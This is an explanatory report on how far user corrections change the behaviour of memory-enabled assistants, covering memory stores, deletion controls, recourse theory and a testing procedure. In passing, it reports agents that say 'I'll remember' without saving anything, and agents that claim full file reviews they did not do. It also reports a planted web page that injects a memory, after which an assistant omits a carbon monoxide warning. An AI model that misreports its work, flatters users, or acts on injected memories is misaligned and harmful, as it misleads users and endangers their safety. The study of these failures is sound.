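# Do corrections from users reliably change how personalized AI assistants behave?

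## How an assistant learns about its user, and where a correction can go

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot that adapts its answers to the person using it. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Each also keeps some record of its users, such as where they live, what they do for a living and whether they eat meat. Some of these details are wrong from the start and others become outdated, so users try to fix them. In this report, a correction is any message, edit, deletion or rating with which a user tries to change an assistant's information about them or its behavior.

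Whether a correction works depends a good deal on where it is applied. The same fact about a user can be stored in half a dozen places at once, and most available controls affect only one or two of them.

### The context window

A model produces each reply from its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers set during training. They don't change as the model chats, and they are normally the same for all users. The context window is the text that the software gives the model for that reply, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes about the user. A fact can influence the reply only if it is in the weights or the context window.

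In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) argues that prompting a model well comes down to controlling the text it receives. Memory features take away some of that control because they add text that the user did not type and may never see. They exist because a new conversation would otherwise start with nothing from earlier ones. A "fresh session" is a new conversation that has access only to what the system stored from earlier ones, not to their text. A correction that worked in one conversation can fail in a later fresh session because it was not carried over.

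### Where an assistant can keep a fact

The conversation itself is the shortest-lived store. A user who types "I am no longer vegetarian" adds that sentence to the context window, where it stays until the conversation ends or grows too long for the window.

Custom instructions last longer because the user writes them once and the software adds them to new conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes them as direct guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes." Google keeps Gemini's instructions until the user deletes them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, so they remain even if the user forgets having written them. Programmers can put similar instructions in rule files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, loads instruction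 files written by the user at the start of every session, according to MemoryPlugin's *How Claude Remembers You Now*.

A saved memory is a note about the user that the system stores separately and supplies to the model in later conversations. In an early version, from February 2024, ChatGPT's hidden instructions gave the model a tool named "bio", as Willison recorded in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*. Any text the model sent to the tool would appear in its context in future conversations. Users could read the list of notes and delete any of them.

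A memory summary is a profile that the system writes and rewrites in the background from many conversations. In May 2025, Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of him. It included his home town, a long account of his programming interests, his fondness for pelicans, and usage statistics that classed 7% of a batch of recent messages as "bad interaction quality". Much of the summary condensed months of chat into a sentence or two, so a line often didn't come from any single remark that he could have gone back and corrected.

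The last place a correction can go is the model's weights. A developer can train a model further for one user, changing its weights or a small add-on to them (per-user fine-tuning), or can use ratings from many users to train a model they all share (pooled feedback). The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as their makers describe them, supply text to the model instead. But conversations can still be used for training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

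An assistant may also directly consult old chat transcripts, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail, without first saving notes from them in these stores.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a user told her assistant two years ago that she was vegetarian. Her diet is now reflected in a saved memory, a line in her memory summary, a custom instruction about recipes, a few dozen chats about lentils and an email confirming a table at a vegetarian restaurant. Today she asks how to roast a chicken and adds, "I am no longer vegetarian." That sentence is in the context window, so the assistant should respect it in its reply. For the assistant to respect it in a new conversation next week, the information has to pass through five steps: extract, store, merge, retrieve and use.

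**Extract.** The software has to pick out the sentence as worth keeping. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature developed, ChatGPT's 2024 system wrote memories only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. Her remark contains no such cue. Later systems can pick up facts that people mention in passing, though they also exclude some. By default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or religious beliefs, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example. This rule probably doesn't cover an ordinary preference for vegetables, but it may well cover a diet that someone keeps for religious or medical reasons. In that case, Claude would store neither the old fact nor the correction unless she had changed the setting.

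**Store.** Next, the system has to put the fact into words. "User is no longer vegetarian" is accurate. "User eats meat" claims more than she said, since she may have added only chicken to her diet. "User asked about roasting a chicken" leaves out the change in her diet. A new session will have to work from whichever version is stored.

In the **merge** step, the system combines the new note with those it already has. A system that only adds notes will store both "vegetarian" and "no longer vegetarian". A system that overwrites has to find every earlier statement that the new one contradicts, including indirect ones such as "prefers restaurants with good meatless options". In OpenAI's example of its own updating, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This case is fairly easy because the date shows when the note needs to change. *Dreaming*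 gives no rule for choosing between an old statement and a newer one that conflicts with it.

**Retrieve.** When she asks for dinner ideas next week, the software selects what goes into the context window. In 2025, ChatGPT placed its summary into every new chat, according to Willison, who cited tests by Johann Rehberger. OpenAI says ChatGPT now looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response, and doesn't search the user's history every time. This selection can go wrong even if the merge was correct. For example, a search for past chats about dinner could easily return the ones about lentils and miss one remark about a chicken.

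**Use.** Finally, the model writes an answer with the retrieved text in its context, and it may give that text too little weight or too much. Giving it too little is common. OpenAI's internal tests put preference adherence at 71.3% for the 2026 system, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. ChatGPT gave the text too much weight when Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked for the dog in a pelican costume. It added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, and when he asked why, its explanation cited his earlier mentions of the town. ChatGPT removed the sign when he told it to. He had not asked it to change the stored fact, and the profile he later printed still gave Half Moon Bay as his home.

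### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT is the best-documented case, partly because OpenAI has publicly rebuilt its memory feature twice. Saved memories, launched in April 2024, were easy to inspect but became outdated. OpenAI compares using them to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls "dreaming", which builds a description of the user from many past chats. It kept saved memories as well, because the first version of dreaming was not good enough to work alone. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as the system updates what it treats as helpful. A correction stored as a saved memory should therefore last until someone removes it, but the next update could keep, drop or make vaguer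 a correction drawn from past chats.

Willison objected to the 2025 change because he could browse and prune the old notes but not the new profile. One workaround he found was to archive a silly conversation so that it would not influence later ones. That workaround now looks outdated, because OpenAI lists archived chats among the places where a user must delete a fact to remove it fully.

The June 2026 system relies entirely on dreaming. OpenAI released it first to paying subscribers in the United States, with free users to follow over the next weeks, after reducing the computing needed to serve them about fivefold. The system continually updates a broad summary. Users can open a page that shows the highlights, add or revise facts about themselves, and say which topics ChatGPT should raise and when. Where the option is available, they can also switch back to the older list of saved memories.

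So users can see the profile again, but only in outline. OpenAI says the summary page may leave out details that are less relevant, that are "unsuitable for the summary", or that come from sources the page does not display individually. A user checking on a correction may therefore find the word "vegetarian" missing from the page even though it is still available to the system. Companies have had reasons to hide such profiles before. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin on an early memory feature for Microsoft's Bing, which was meant to let users see and edit their profiles. People were so offended by lines like "Has narcissistic tendencies" that the team hid them.

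### What ChatGPT's controls do

The summary page lets a user type a correction into a text field, or highlight a passage and correct it. It also offers "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this option reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source in place, although the label sounds like deletion. If our former vegetarian chose it to stop the tofu suggestions, the chats and emails behind them would remain.

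The more drastic option, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the remembered information in the summary and switches the feature off, but it does not delete past chats. If she later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats, including memories about lentils.

Chats and saved memories are stored separately, and deleting a fact from one does not delete it from the other. Deleting the chat in which she first said she was vegetarian may leave a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves every mention in old chats. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then clear the fact from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), Library files and connected apps if it also appears there. Disconnecting an app stops future access to it but does not delete conversations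 that already used its content. Deletions and updates can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

A "Sources" button that may appear under a personalized answer can help the user find the copies. It shows, for instance, the chat or email that contributed to the answer, and the user can sometimes correct or delete the item from there. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

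It also matters which conversation the user happens to be in when she makes the correction:

- Temporary chats do not create or update memories. Since August 2026 users have been able to let a temporary chat draw on existing memories, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record. She could therefore run into the vegetarian assumption there, correct it, and lose the correction when the chat ends, unless she saves the chat.
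- Locked chats, new in October 2026, can use regular memory, but messages that she sends while the lock is on do not personalize her other chats.
- A project (a folder of related chats) can have project-only memory. A correction inside it stays inside, and one that she makes elsewhere does not get in.

These are sensible privacy features, and they work by stopping information from travelling. A correction is information too.

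### Claude and Gemini

Claude's memory design has changed at least as often as ChatGPT's. According to Willison, in September 2025 Claude began each conversation with nothing from earlier ones and searched the raw transcripts of past chats when the user asked it to. Anthropic then introduced a summary that was refreshed every 24 hours, which some enterprise customers still have. The current version saves short notes by topic during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can open a topic and edit or delete it, or tell Claude in a chat what to change. The update applies from the next conversation, which is about as clear a promise on timing as any of the three companies makes.

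Under the old summary, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from memory. Anthropic says that under the new topics, those memories remain, and the user has to delete them one by one. Searching past chats is a separate feature with its own switch, so an old transcript can still turn up after the user has corrected a topic.

In August 2026, Google told users to delete a past chat if they wanted to stop Gemini from personalizing with information from it, which was the opposite of Claude's new rule. If the fact came from a connected app, she would have to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect the app, according to Google, because either one could supply it again. If she deletes only the restaurant email, the change may take days to show.

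In November Google added a Memory summary, which groups personal details into categories and lets users edit them, remove them or view a history of changes. Officially it is for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account abroad. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tested it by typing an instruction to remove the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could no longer say how many cats she had, but it could still report that she had made a change concerning cats. This is one reporter's trial of one fact, but it shows that a deletion can work and still leave a trace of its subject.

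### The routes compared

Memory settings and training settings are separate, though Google long tied them together. Under its August rules, one setting controlled both whether Gemini saved a user's chats and whether Google could train on them. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported in mid-November that users would soon be able to keep their history while opting out of training. Ratings fall under training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal for an April 2025 model update, and a rating used this way changes the model for everyone.

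| Correction route | What it alters | For whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying so in a conversation | The context window, and memory if the system extracts the statement | This user, in this conversation; in later ones only through memory | The next reply. Memory: next conversation in Claude, no fixed time in ChatGPT |
| Editing custom instructions or a rule file | Standing text that the user wrote | This user | New conversations or sessions |
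| Editing or deleting a saved memory (ChatGPT) or topic (Claude) | One stored note; old chats stay as they were | This user | Claude: next conversation. ChatGPT: no fixed time |
| Correcting the memory summary | The profile, but not the chats, files or apps behind it | This user | ChatGPT: no fixed time. Gemini: soon after the edit in Ellis's trial |
| Choosing "Don't mention this again" (ChatGPT) | How often the fact comes up; the source remains | This user | Future responses, with no fixed time |
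| Deleting a chat | The transcript. Notes from it can survive in ChatGPT and Claude; Gemini stops using the chat to personalize | This user | No fixed time |
| Turning off "Reference chat history" (ChatGPT) | What the system derived from past chats; the chats and saved memories remain | This user | Deletion within 30 days |
| Deleting an item in a connected app | The original item, but not chats that already used it | This user | Gemini: possibly days |
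| Rating an answer | Possibly the weights of a later model | Everyone who uses that model | After further training and a new release, if at all |

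## What a reliable correction would have to do

Judging these routes requires a standard for what a correction should achieve. Two useful ideas come from research on models that decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a public benefit. Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to change an automated system's output by taking actions open to them. Contestability is a person's ability to challenge an output as wrong and have it reviewed and reversed. A rejected borrower might use recourse by paying off a debt, or contest the decision by showing that the debt was never hers.

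### Recourse: the cheapest way to a different answer

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have had to be different for a decision to go their way. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is told that an income of £45,000 would have got them the loan. A lender can produce such statements without explaining how its model works, by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's details that would get the loan approved.

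Comparing a person with an imaginary applicant doesn't always show them what they could change. When Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts law students' grades, one result was that a student would have had an average predicted grade if they had scored 33.5 on the entrance exam and been white. This is good evidence of bias, but it is useless as advice because the student can't change their race.

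Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limited the search to changes that a person can make. They describe the person by a list of features *x*, such as income and debt. The model *f* returns −1 for a rejection and +1 for an approval. An action *a* is a change to the features, and *A(x)* is the set of changes open to this person. Recourse is then the solution to

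$$\min_a \ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x).$$

In words: of all the changes she could make, find the cheapest one that turns the no into a yes.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by doubling their income in thousands of pounds, then subtracting three times their debt in thousands and a further 60. It lends to anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 60 − 30 − 60 = −30. She can make up the 30 points by earning £15,000 more, by clearing her debt, or by doing half of each. If each extra £1,000 of income takes her three units of effort and each £1,000 of debt she repays takes two, the raise takes 45 units, the mixture 32.5 and the repayment 20, so she should pay off the debt.

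The answer depends heavily on how the system measures the difficulty of a change, and people differ in what they find hard. Ustun and colleagues measure difficulty by how many percentiles of the population a person would have to move up on a feature, which treats all features as equally hard to change unless an expert says otherwise. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) have people rank or score their own preferences before the system recommends anything.

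### Why recourse can be missing, or expire

Suppose the bank also takes 200 points from anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan. An applicant who has defaulted would have to clear her debt and earn £130,000. If the most she could plausibly earn is £50,000, she has no recourse.

Ustun and colleagues found this problem in data on 30,000 credit card holders. As they made their models use fewer features, accuracy hardly changed, but fewer people had any way to get approved. For those who did, the median change they needed to make nearly doubled, from 20 percentiles to 39. The cause was a feature recording whether the person had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one for *recent* defaults would give people who had defaulted a way to get approved. In *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues call a prediction "fixed" if no action available to the person can change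 it. They look for fixed predictions by working out every set of feature values a person could reach and checking the model's prediction for each.

Even good advice can stop working when the model changes. Suppose our first applicant clears her debt, which brings her score to exactly zero under the old formula. Meanwhile, the bank has retrained its model on newer data, and the 60 in its formula has become 65. When she applies again, she scores −5 and is rejected a second time.

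Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model, generated recourse for the people it rejected, trained the same type of model on a second dataset, and counted how much of the recourse still worked. The pairs of datasets were bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and the original and corrected versions of a German credit dataset. The share of recourse that retraining voided ranged from none to all. On the bail records, with recourse generated by the same method, it was under 1% for one type of model and 100% for another, and high accuracy did not prevent these losses.

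They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that recourse is more likely to lapse when it requires smaller changes from a person. The smallest sufficient change takes her only just past the decision threshold, so a small shift in the threshold puts her back on the wrong side. Methods that look for the smallest change therefore produce advice that is easily invalidated.

Other people's actions can also invalidate recourse. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) analyzes cases where some people ask a company to delete their data, the company updates its model, and recourse given to others stops working. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) explain in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that following the advice can have the same effect. If an employer's model rewards activity on the programming site GitHub, rejected applicants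 may install tools that generate activity automatically. The next version of the model will then stop rewarding activity because it indicates little about an applicant. A master's degree is safer advice because it makes the applicant better at the job. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call recommendations that reward gaming "moving goalposts".

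To make recourse last longer, Wachter and colleagues suggest freezing the model for the person concerned, or having the lender agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) design advice to stay valid for a chosen length of time. They measure reliability as the share of people who were accepted among those who followed the advice and reapplied within that time.

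### Contestability: showing that the answer was wrong

Recourse assumes that the decision was correct and helps the person change her circumstances, while contestability allows that the decision may have been a mistake. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) say that recourse aims to change a future decision and contestation aims to change a past one.

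*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally defines normatively and epistemically correct decisions. For a loan, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to lend exactly when *y* = 1. The bank can't see *y*, so it relies on her features *x*. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with those features repays, and let *τ* be the probability above which the bank is willing to lend. The epistemically correct decision is to lend exactly when *p(x)* > *τ*. The bank's actual decision rests on only an estimate of *p(x)* and a record of her features that may contain errors.

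A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. A decision can be contestable in one way but not the other. If 60% of people with a loan applicant's features repay and the bank requires 80%, rejecting her is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively wrong if she would have repaid.

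Both definitions hold the bank to its own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections such as the claim that 80% is too strict. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse its decision.

One possible error is an incorrect feature value. For example, the bank might have attached a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. If the model would approve the applicant with the right data, the bank has no good reason to stand by its rejection, unless it argues that its own model is unreliable.

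Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about the same person. This can happen because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start it off, and different choices can produce different models with similar overall accuracy. If 30 out of 100 such models approve a bank's applicant and 70 reject her, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever answer is right. The bank then needs a reason to prefer the model it happened to pick.

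The last is overruling evidence, which means relevant facts the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating might produce drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given the data the software had, but it no longer is. Such evidence is often as close as anyone can get to a normative challenge because, for example, a bank can't yet observe whether a loan will be repaid years from now.

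Standard explanations are less useful here than their supporters hope. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation clashes with a sound human intuition, it can show an error somewhere near the person's data, but the decision about that person may still be right. They recommend letting people query the model with other inputs, and Huang and Grote independently propose allowing a limited number of such queries. The person affected by the decision would still have to find the error.

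### A standard for assistants

These works deal with decisions such as loans, hiring and accusations of cheating. Applying them to assistants that remember their users is this report's own step, and the standard that follows is its own too:

*A correction is reliable if an affordable action makes the wanted behavior likely within its scope, keeps it likely over time, and changes little outside that scope.*

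The scope of a correction is the set of situations the user means it to cover. When our former vegetarian says she now eats meat, she means her own dinners and probably not the menu for a vegetarian friend's birthday. Uptake is how much more often the assistant behaves as asked than it would have without the correction. Persistence is whether the change lasts through later conversations and updates. Spillover is a change in behavior outside the correction's scope.

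The standard can take the same form as the recourse problem. For a correction *c*, choose a minimum success rate *r*, a period *T* and a limit on spillover *ε*. Then find

$$\min_c \ \text{cost}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{wanted behavior} \mid c, s, t) \ge r$$

for every situation *s* in scope and every time *t* up to *T*, with spillover of at most *ε*. The probability is there because an assistant may follow a correction on some occasions and ignore it on others. It has a precedent in one of the methods that König and colleagues describe, which looks for the least costly action that brings approval with at least a chosen probability.

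High uptake alone does not make a correction reliable. Suppose a user wants meat in most of her recipes, and the assistant suggests meat dishes 5% of the time before she corrects it and 45% of the time afterward. The uptake is 40 percentage points, but she would still be right to call the correction unreliable. Conversely, an assistant that already kept its answers short 95% of the time has little room for uptake. Reporting the success rate alongside uptake shows both how often the user gets what she wants and whether the correction had anything to do with it.

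No single value of *r* suits every correction. A user who likes short answers can tolerate one long answer in ten, but one recipe with nuts in ten is far too many for a user with a nut allergy. How long a correction should last also varies. An assistant should stop applying "I'm working from Lisbon this month" when the month ends.

The affordability condition rules out corrections that take unreasonable effort or make the user give up too much. Turning off an assistant's memory may well stop it from mentioning tofu, but it also discards everything useful the assistant had learned. Ustun and colleagues give a financial example, in which someone earning $50,000 a year could technically change a model's decision by raising her income to $1 million. Repeating "I eat meat now" takes only a few seconds, but a correction that the user has to repeat in every conversation isn't reliable. Fully removing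 a fact from ChatGPT can mean finding and deleting it in several places. How much effort is reasonable depends on the person and the fact.

Users of an assistant can also lack recourse. If the assistant has inferred something that isn't shown on any page the user can open, she may not know what to change. She can still type an objection, but if no message or setting available to her makes a lasting difference, she is in the same position as the borrower with the old default.

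### Preferences, facts and claims about the world

A user who wants shorter answers is asking the assistant to behave differently in future, which calls for recourse, but she isn't claiming that it made an error. A user whose profile wrongly lists a dog has grounds to contest a false claim, and she may reasonably expect the assistant to stop relying on it everywhere, even where the dog isn't mentioned.

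All three kinds of evidence have rough counterparts here. The imaginary dog is an incorrect feature value. Overruling evidence corresponds to a memory that is true but incomplete. For example, the assistant recommends cheap hotels because it knows that the user is a student, and she points out that a conference is paying for this trip. She only needs to add that fact for this trip, not change the memory. Predictive multiplicity would appear if the assistant read the same old chats several times and sometimes concluded that she was a nurse and other times that she was caring for a sick parent. The assistant should ask her before adding either conclusion to her profile.

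What the assistant should do also depends on how much authority the user has over the subject.

| Kind of correction | Example | Who or what settles it | What a reliable correction achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | "Keep your answers short" | The user | The assistant follows the preference within its scope |
| Fact about oneself | "I don't have a dog" | Usually the user | The assistant stops relying on the false claim and uses the true one |
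| Claim about the world | "Amoxicillin isn't a penicillin" | The evidence | The assistant changes its answer if the user is right, and otherwise keeps it and explains why |

Preferences are the easiest case. Users can change their minds about what they like, and they don't have to give a recipe assistant a reason. Other considerations may limit what the assistant does for them, but those limits don't make users wrong about what they want.

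People usually know more about their own lives than an assistant does, so it should normally accept what they say. It shouldn't demand proof that someone has no dog, for example. But people can misremember a date or misunderstand a diagnosis, and sometimes they have a reason to mislead. If saying "I'm 18" or "I'm a doctor" gets someone answers that the assistant would otherwise withhold, the claim is a little like the automated GitHub activity, because it may change the output without changing the fact that the output is supposed to depend on. More checking is reasonable for claims like these, but not for a preferred name or a home town.

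Claims about the world are different because users have no special authority over them. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, for example, and an assistant that agreed with a user who said otherwise could endanger someone with an allergy. An assistant that accepted every correction of this kind would score perfectly on uptake, but it would be sycophantic, meaning that it would agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A reliable assistant should change its answer when the user gives good evidence, but not when the user merely insists.

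One message can contain more than one kind of correction. "I'm allergic to penicillin, so give me amoxicillin instead" combines a fact about the user, which the assistant should take seriously, with the false assumption that amoxicillin is not a penicillin, which it should reject. It would be a bad mistake to store the whole message as the user's wishes, or to reject all of it and lose the information about the allergy.

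### An early trial with a chatbot

*Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) applies recourse to a chatbot, focusing on toxicity filters. These filters estimate how likely text is to be offensive and block it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. They often misjudge the language of marginalized groups, and could block a reasonable answer to "What is queer theory?"

The researchers compared two versions of a filter on Chinchilla, an older language model. The fixed version blocked any reply that scored 0.35 or more out of 1. The version with recourse blocked replies that scored 0.7 or more. For scores between 0.35 and 0.7, it listed the suspect phrases and let the user decide whether to see the reply, and then whether the filter should allow similar wording in future. Thirty volunteers at Google DeepMind tried both versions in random order, talking about identity for up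 to ten minutes each time. Three failed an attention check, which left 27 for the analysis.

People chose to see the reply every time they had the option, and they chose to adjust the filter for later messages 68.3% of the time. The filter intervened an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 in the fixed version. Usability rose from 58.9 to 66.8 on a 100-point scale.

But participants agreed less that the chatbot "allows me to modify its responses" when they had recourse than when they didn't. The difference was 0.81 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.56). They also agreed less, by 0.72 points, that modifying its responses was easy.

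It is fair to say that participants felt less in control, but only in the sense of being able to change the chatbot's responses, which is what the questions were about. The new control changed only which responses the filter blocked, so it couldn't help with other problems with Chinchilla's responses. In two conversations, the model kept writing in Chinese although the participants asked for English. Chien and colleagues suggest that having some control may have led people to expect more control, which is plausible, but they did not measure expectations. The sample was also small and drawn from staff groups interested in responsible AI, and the model was far weaker than today's.

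By the standard above, the filter did fairly well on uptake. Each choice lasted only for the session, so the trial could not test persistence. Approving a two- or three-word phrase also risked spillover, because it exempted the phrase from later scoring in any context. Someone who accepted a reclaimed slur in a friendly discussion might not want to see it used as an insult.

The result suggests that memory controls, too, can work as designed and still disappoint people who expected them to do more. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" seems a likely example, because it leaves the source of the information in place.

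### Where the comparison with a loan breaks down

An assistant's assumption about a user can affect many separate replies. If it assumes someone is vegetarian, that can affect a recipe today and a restaurant suggestion next week, and changing one reply leaves the others as they were. A loan application, by contrast, ends in a formal yes or no, so everyone can tell when the answer has changed. For many preferences, it's also unclear what counts as a successful correction. For example, when a user asks for shorter answers, the next one can be shorter than before and still too long.

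In the loan formula, an action either produces an approval or it doesn't, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. One good reply after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked. Testing that takes repeated trials with and without the correction. Unlike the borrower, the user can try again at once.

For the simple models that Ustun and colleagues studied, a computer can prove that no action available to the borrower would lead to approval. Nobody can tell an assistant's user for certain that no correction will work, because the number of things she might type is practically unlimited. Even if ten different corrections fail, an eleventh might work.

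The biggest difference is how often an assistant changes. Banks retrain their models from time to time, while an assistant's notes can change with every conversation, and the company may also replace the underlying model. Some causes of expired recourse matter less here, because one user's correction to her own notes does not normally affect anyone else's assistant unless it also becomes training data. But the experiment by Rawal and colleagues, in which one model replaced another, is close to what assistant users ordinarily experience. Their proof about recourse that requires only small changes does not carry over directly, since it concerns distance from a decision boundary. Still, the correction that takes a user the least effort, a passing remark, is also the easiest for the system to lose.

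Freezing the assistant for a user who has corrected it, as Wachter and colleagues suggest for lending models, would preserve the correction but would also stop the assistant from learning anything else, including the user's next correction. A promise about one fact or instruction is more practical. Google makes this kind of promise when it says that Gemini's saved instructions remain until the user deletes them, but it promises only that Gemini will keep an instruction, not how often Gemini will follow it.

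## Testing whether a correction worked

In an evening, a user can run a small test of whether the assistant follows a correction and whether the correction affects its other behavior. Repeating the test later shows whether the change lasted. An auditor or developer can do the same with more tasks and better controls.

### Why "Got it, I'll remember" is not evidence

An assistant generates its acknowledgment of a correction like any other text. Saving a note is a separate operation, and it may never happen. In experiments reported in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents that agreed to remember or apply a user's claim wrote it down in only 68.6% of runs. The voice assistant in *Jarvis* (2026) avoids this problem by announcing that it has saved something only after the system confirms the write. But a user can't tell from the acknowledgment alone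 whether her assistant works this way.

Agents' reports on their own work are unreliable more generally. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files, then compared their final reports with the logs. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Reviewing files differs from remembering a diet, so these rates don't carry over to memory, but they are a good reason to check whether a correction worked rather than rely on the assistant's report.

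Asking "What do you know about my diet?" is a better check, though it tests only recall. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested recall and behavior separately for 1,000 preferences of fictional users. One question asked about the preference directly, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In a separate session, the user asked for something the preference should affect, such as a plan for a spring picnic. When users had stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. GPT-4o is an old model, but even the best system in the study acted on no more than about two-thirds of what it recalled. Coding agents have the same problem. According to *TellOnce* (2026), an agent may acknowledge a correction and repeat the rule in its plan, then break it.

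### The procedure

1. Write down the wanted behavior and its scope before running anything. "Stop assuming I'm vegetarian" is too vague to score. "When I ask for dinner ideas for myself, at least one of the first three contains meat" is clear enough for someone else to apply. Set the minimum success rate, the period and the spillover limit now too.
2. Write one set of tasks inside the scope and another outside it. None of them should mention the correction or hint at it.
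3. Run every task with and without the correction, keeping the wording, the settings and the rest of the memory the same.
4. Start a fresh session for each task.
5. Repeat the whole comparison after some days, and again after a memory or model update. The version without the correction needs repeating too, because an update can change what the assistant does by default.

Developers can do the third step properly by copying a user's memory and editing one line of the copy. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models this way on 100 everyday questions. In one comparison, the other version had three irrelevant lines, so that a longer memory could not explain the difference. A user has only one account, so she has to run her tasks before and after the correction. If the company updates the model in between, she can't separate the effect of the update from that of the correction.

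The test can also contaminate the assistant's memory, since forty requests for dinner ideas are forty more chats for it to learn from. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, avoided this by running each test on an isolated copy of the memory and discarding any changes. They also ran each test three times because the answers vary. A ChatGPT user can approximate an isolated copy with temporary chats that use existing memories, although these may not behave exactly like ordinary chats.

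Li and colleagues had assistants choose how to deal with a user, for example whether to ask before acting, and compared memory systems with two reference conditions. With no memory, the assistants picked the user's preferred option 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. The best memory system raised this to 59.2%. When the prompt contained the right answer, every model chose correctly at least 96% of the time. So the models could choose correctly, and the problem was mostly getting the preference to them. A user can run the same check by typing "I eat meat" into the request itself. If the assistant still suggests lentils, rewording the stored note probably won't help.

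Spillover is harder to spot, because a bad answer can look fine. Cahyono found that one stored line, "Prefers short, simple answers", raised the share of answers missing critical information from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. In the same experiments, a web page planted a stronger preference for very short answers without warnings. When a user with an attached garage then asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini answered only "Under an eave or awning", with no warning about carbon monoxide. Testers therefore need to list what an answer must contain before they read it.

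### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. Our former vegetarian tells her assistant that she eats meat now, and a friend helps her test the correction. They write 40 requests for her own dinners and 40 that the correction shouldn't affect. Some of the second set are about meals for Priya, a friend whose vegetarian diet is also in the assistant's memory, and others have nothing to do with food. An answer in that set counts as a fault if it offers Priya meat or brings up the user's diet for no reason.

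| Tasks | Without the correction | With the correction | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope: answer complies | 12 of 40 | 30 of 40 | +45 points | about 25 to 65 |
| Out of scope: answer has a fault | 2 of 40 | 10 of 40 | +20 points | about 5 to 35 |

Uptake here is 75% minus 30%, or 45 points. The usual approximation for its 95% interval is

$$0.45 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{40} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40}} \approx 0.45 \pm 0.20.$$

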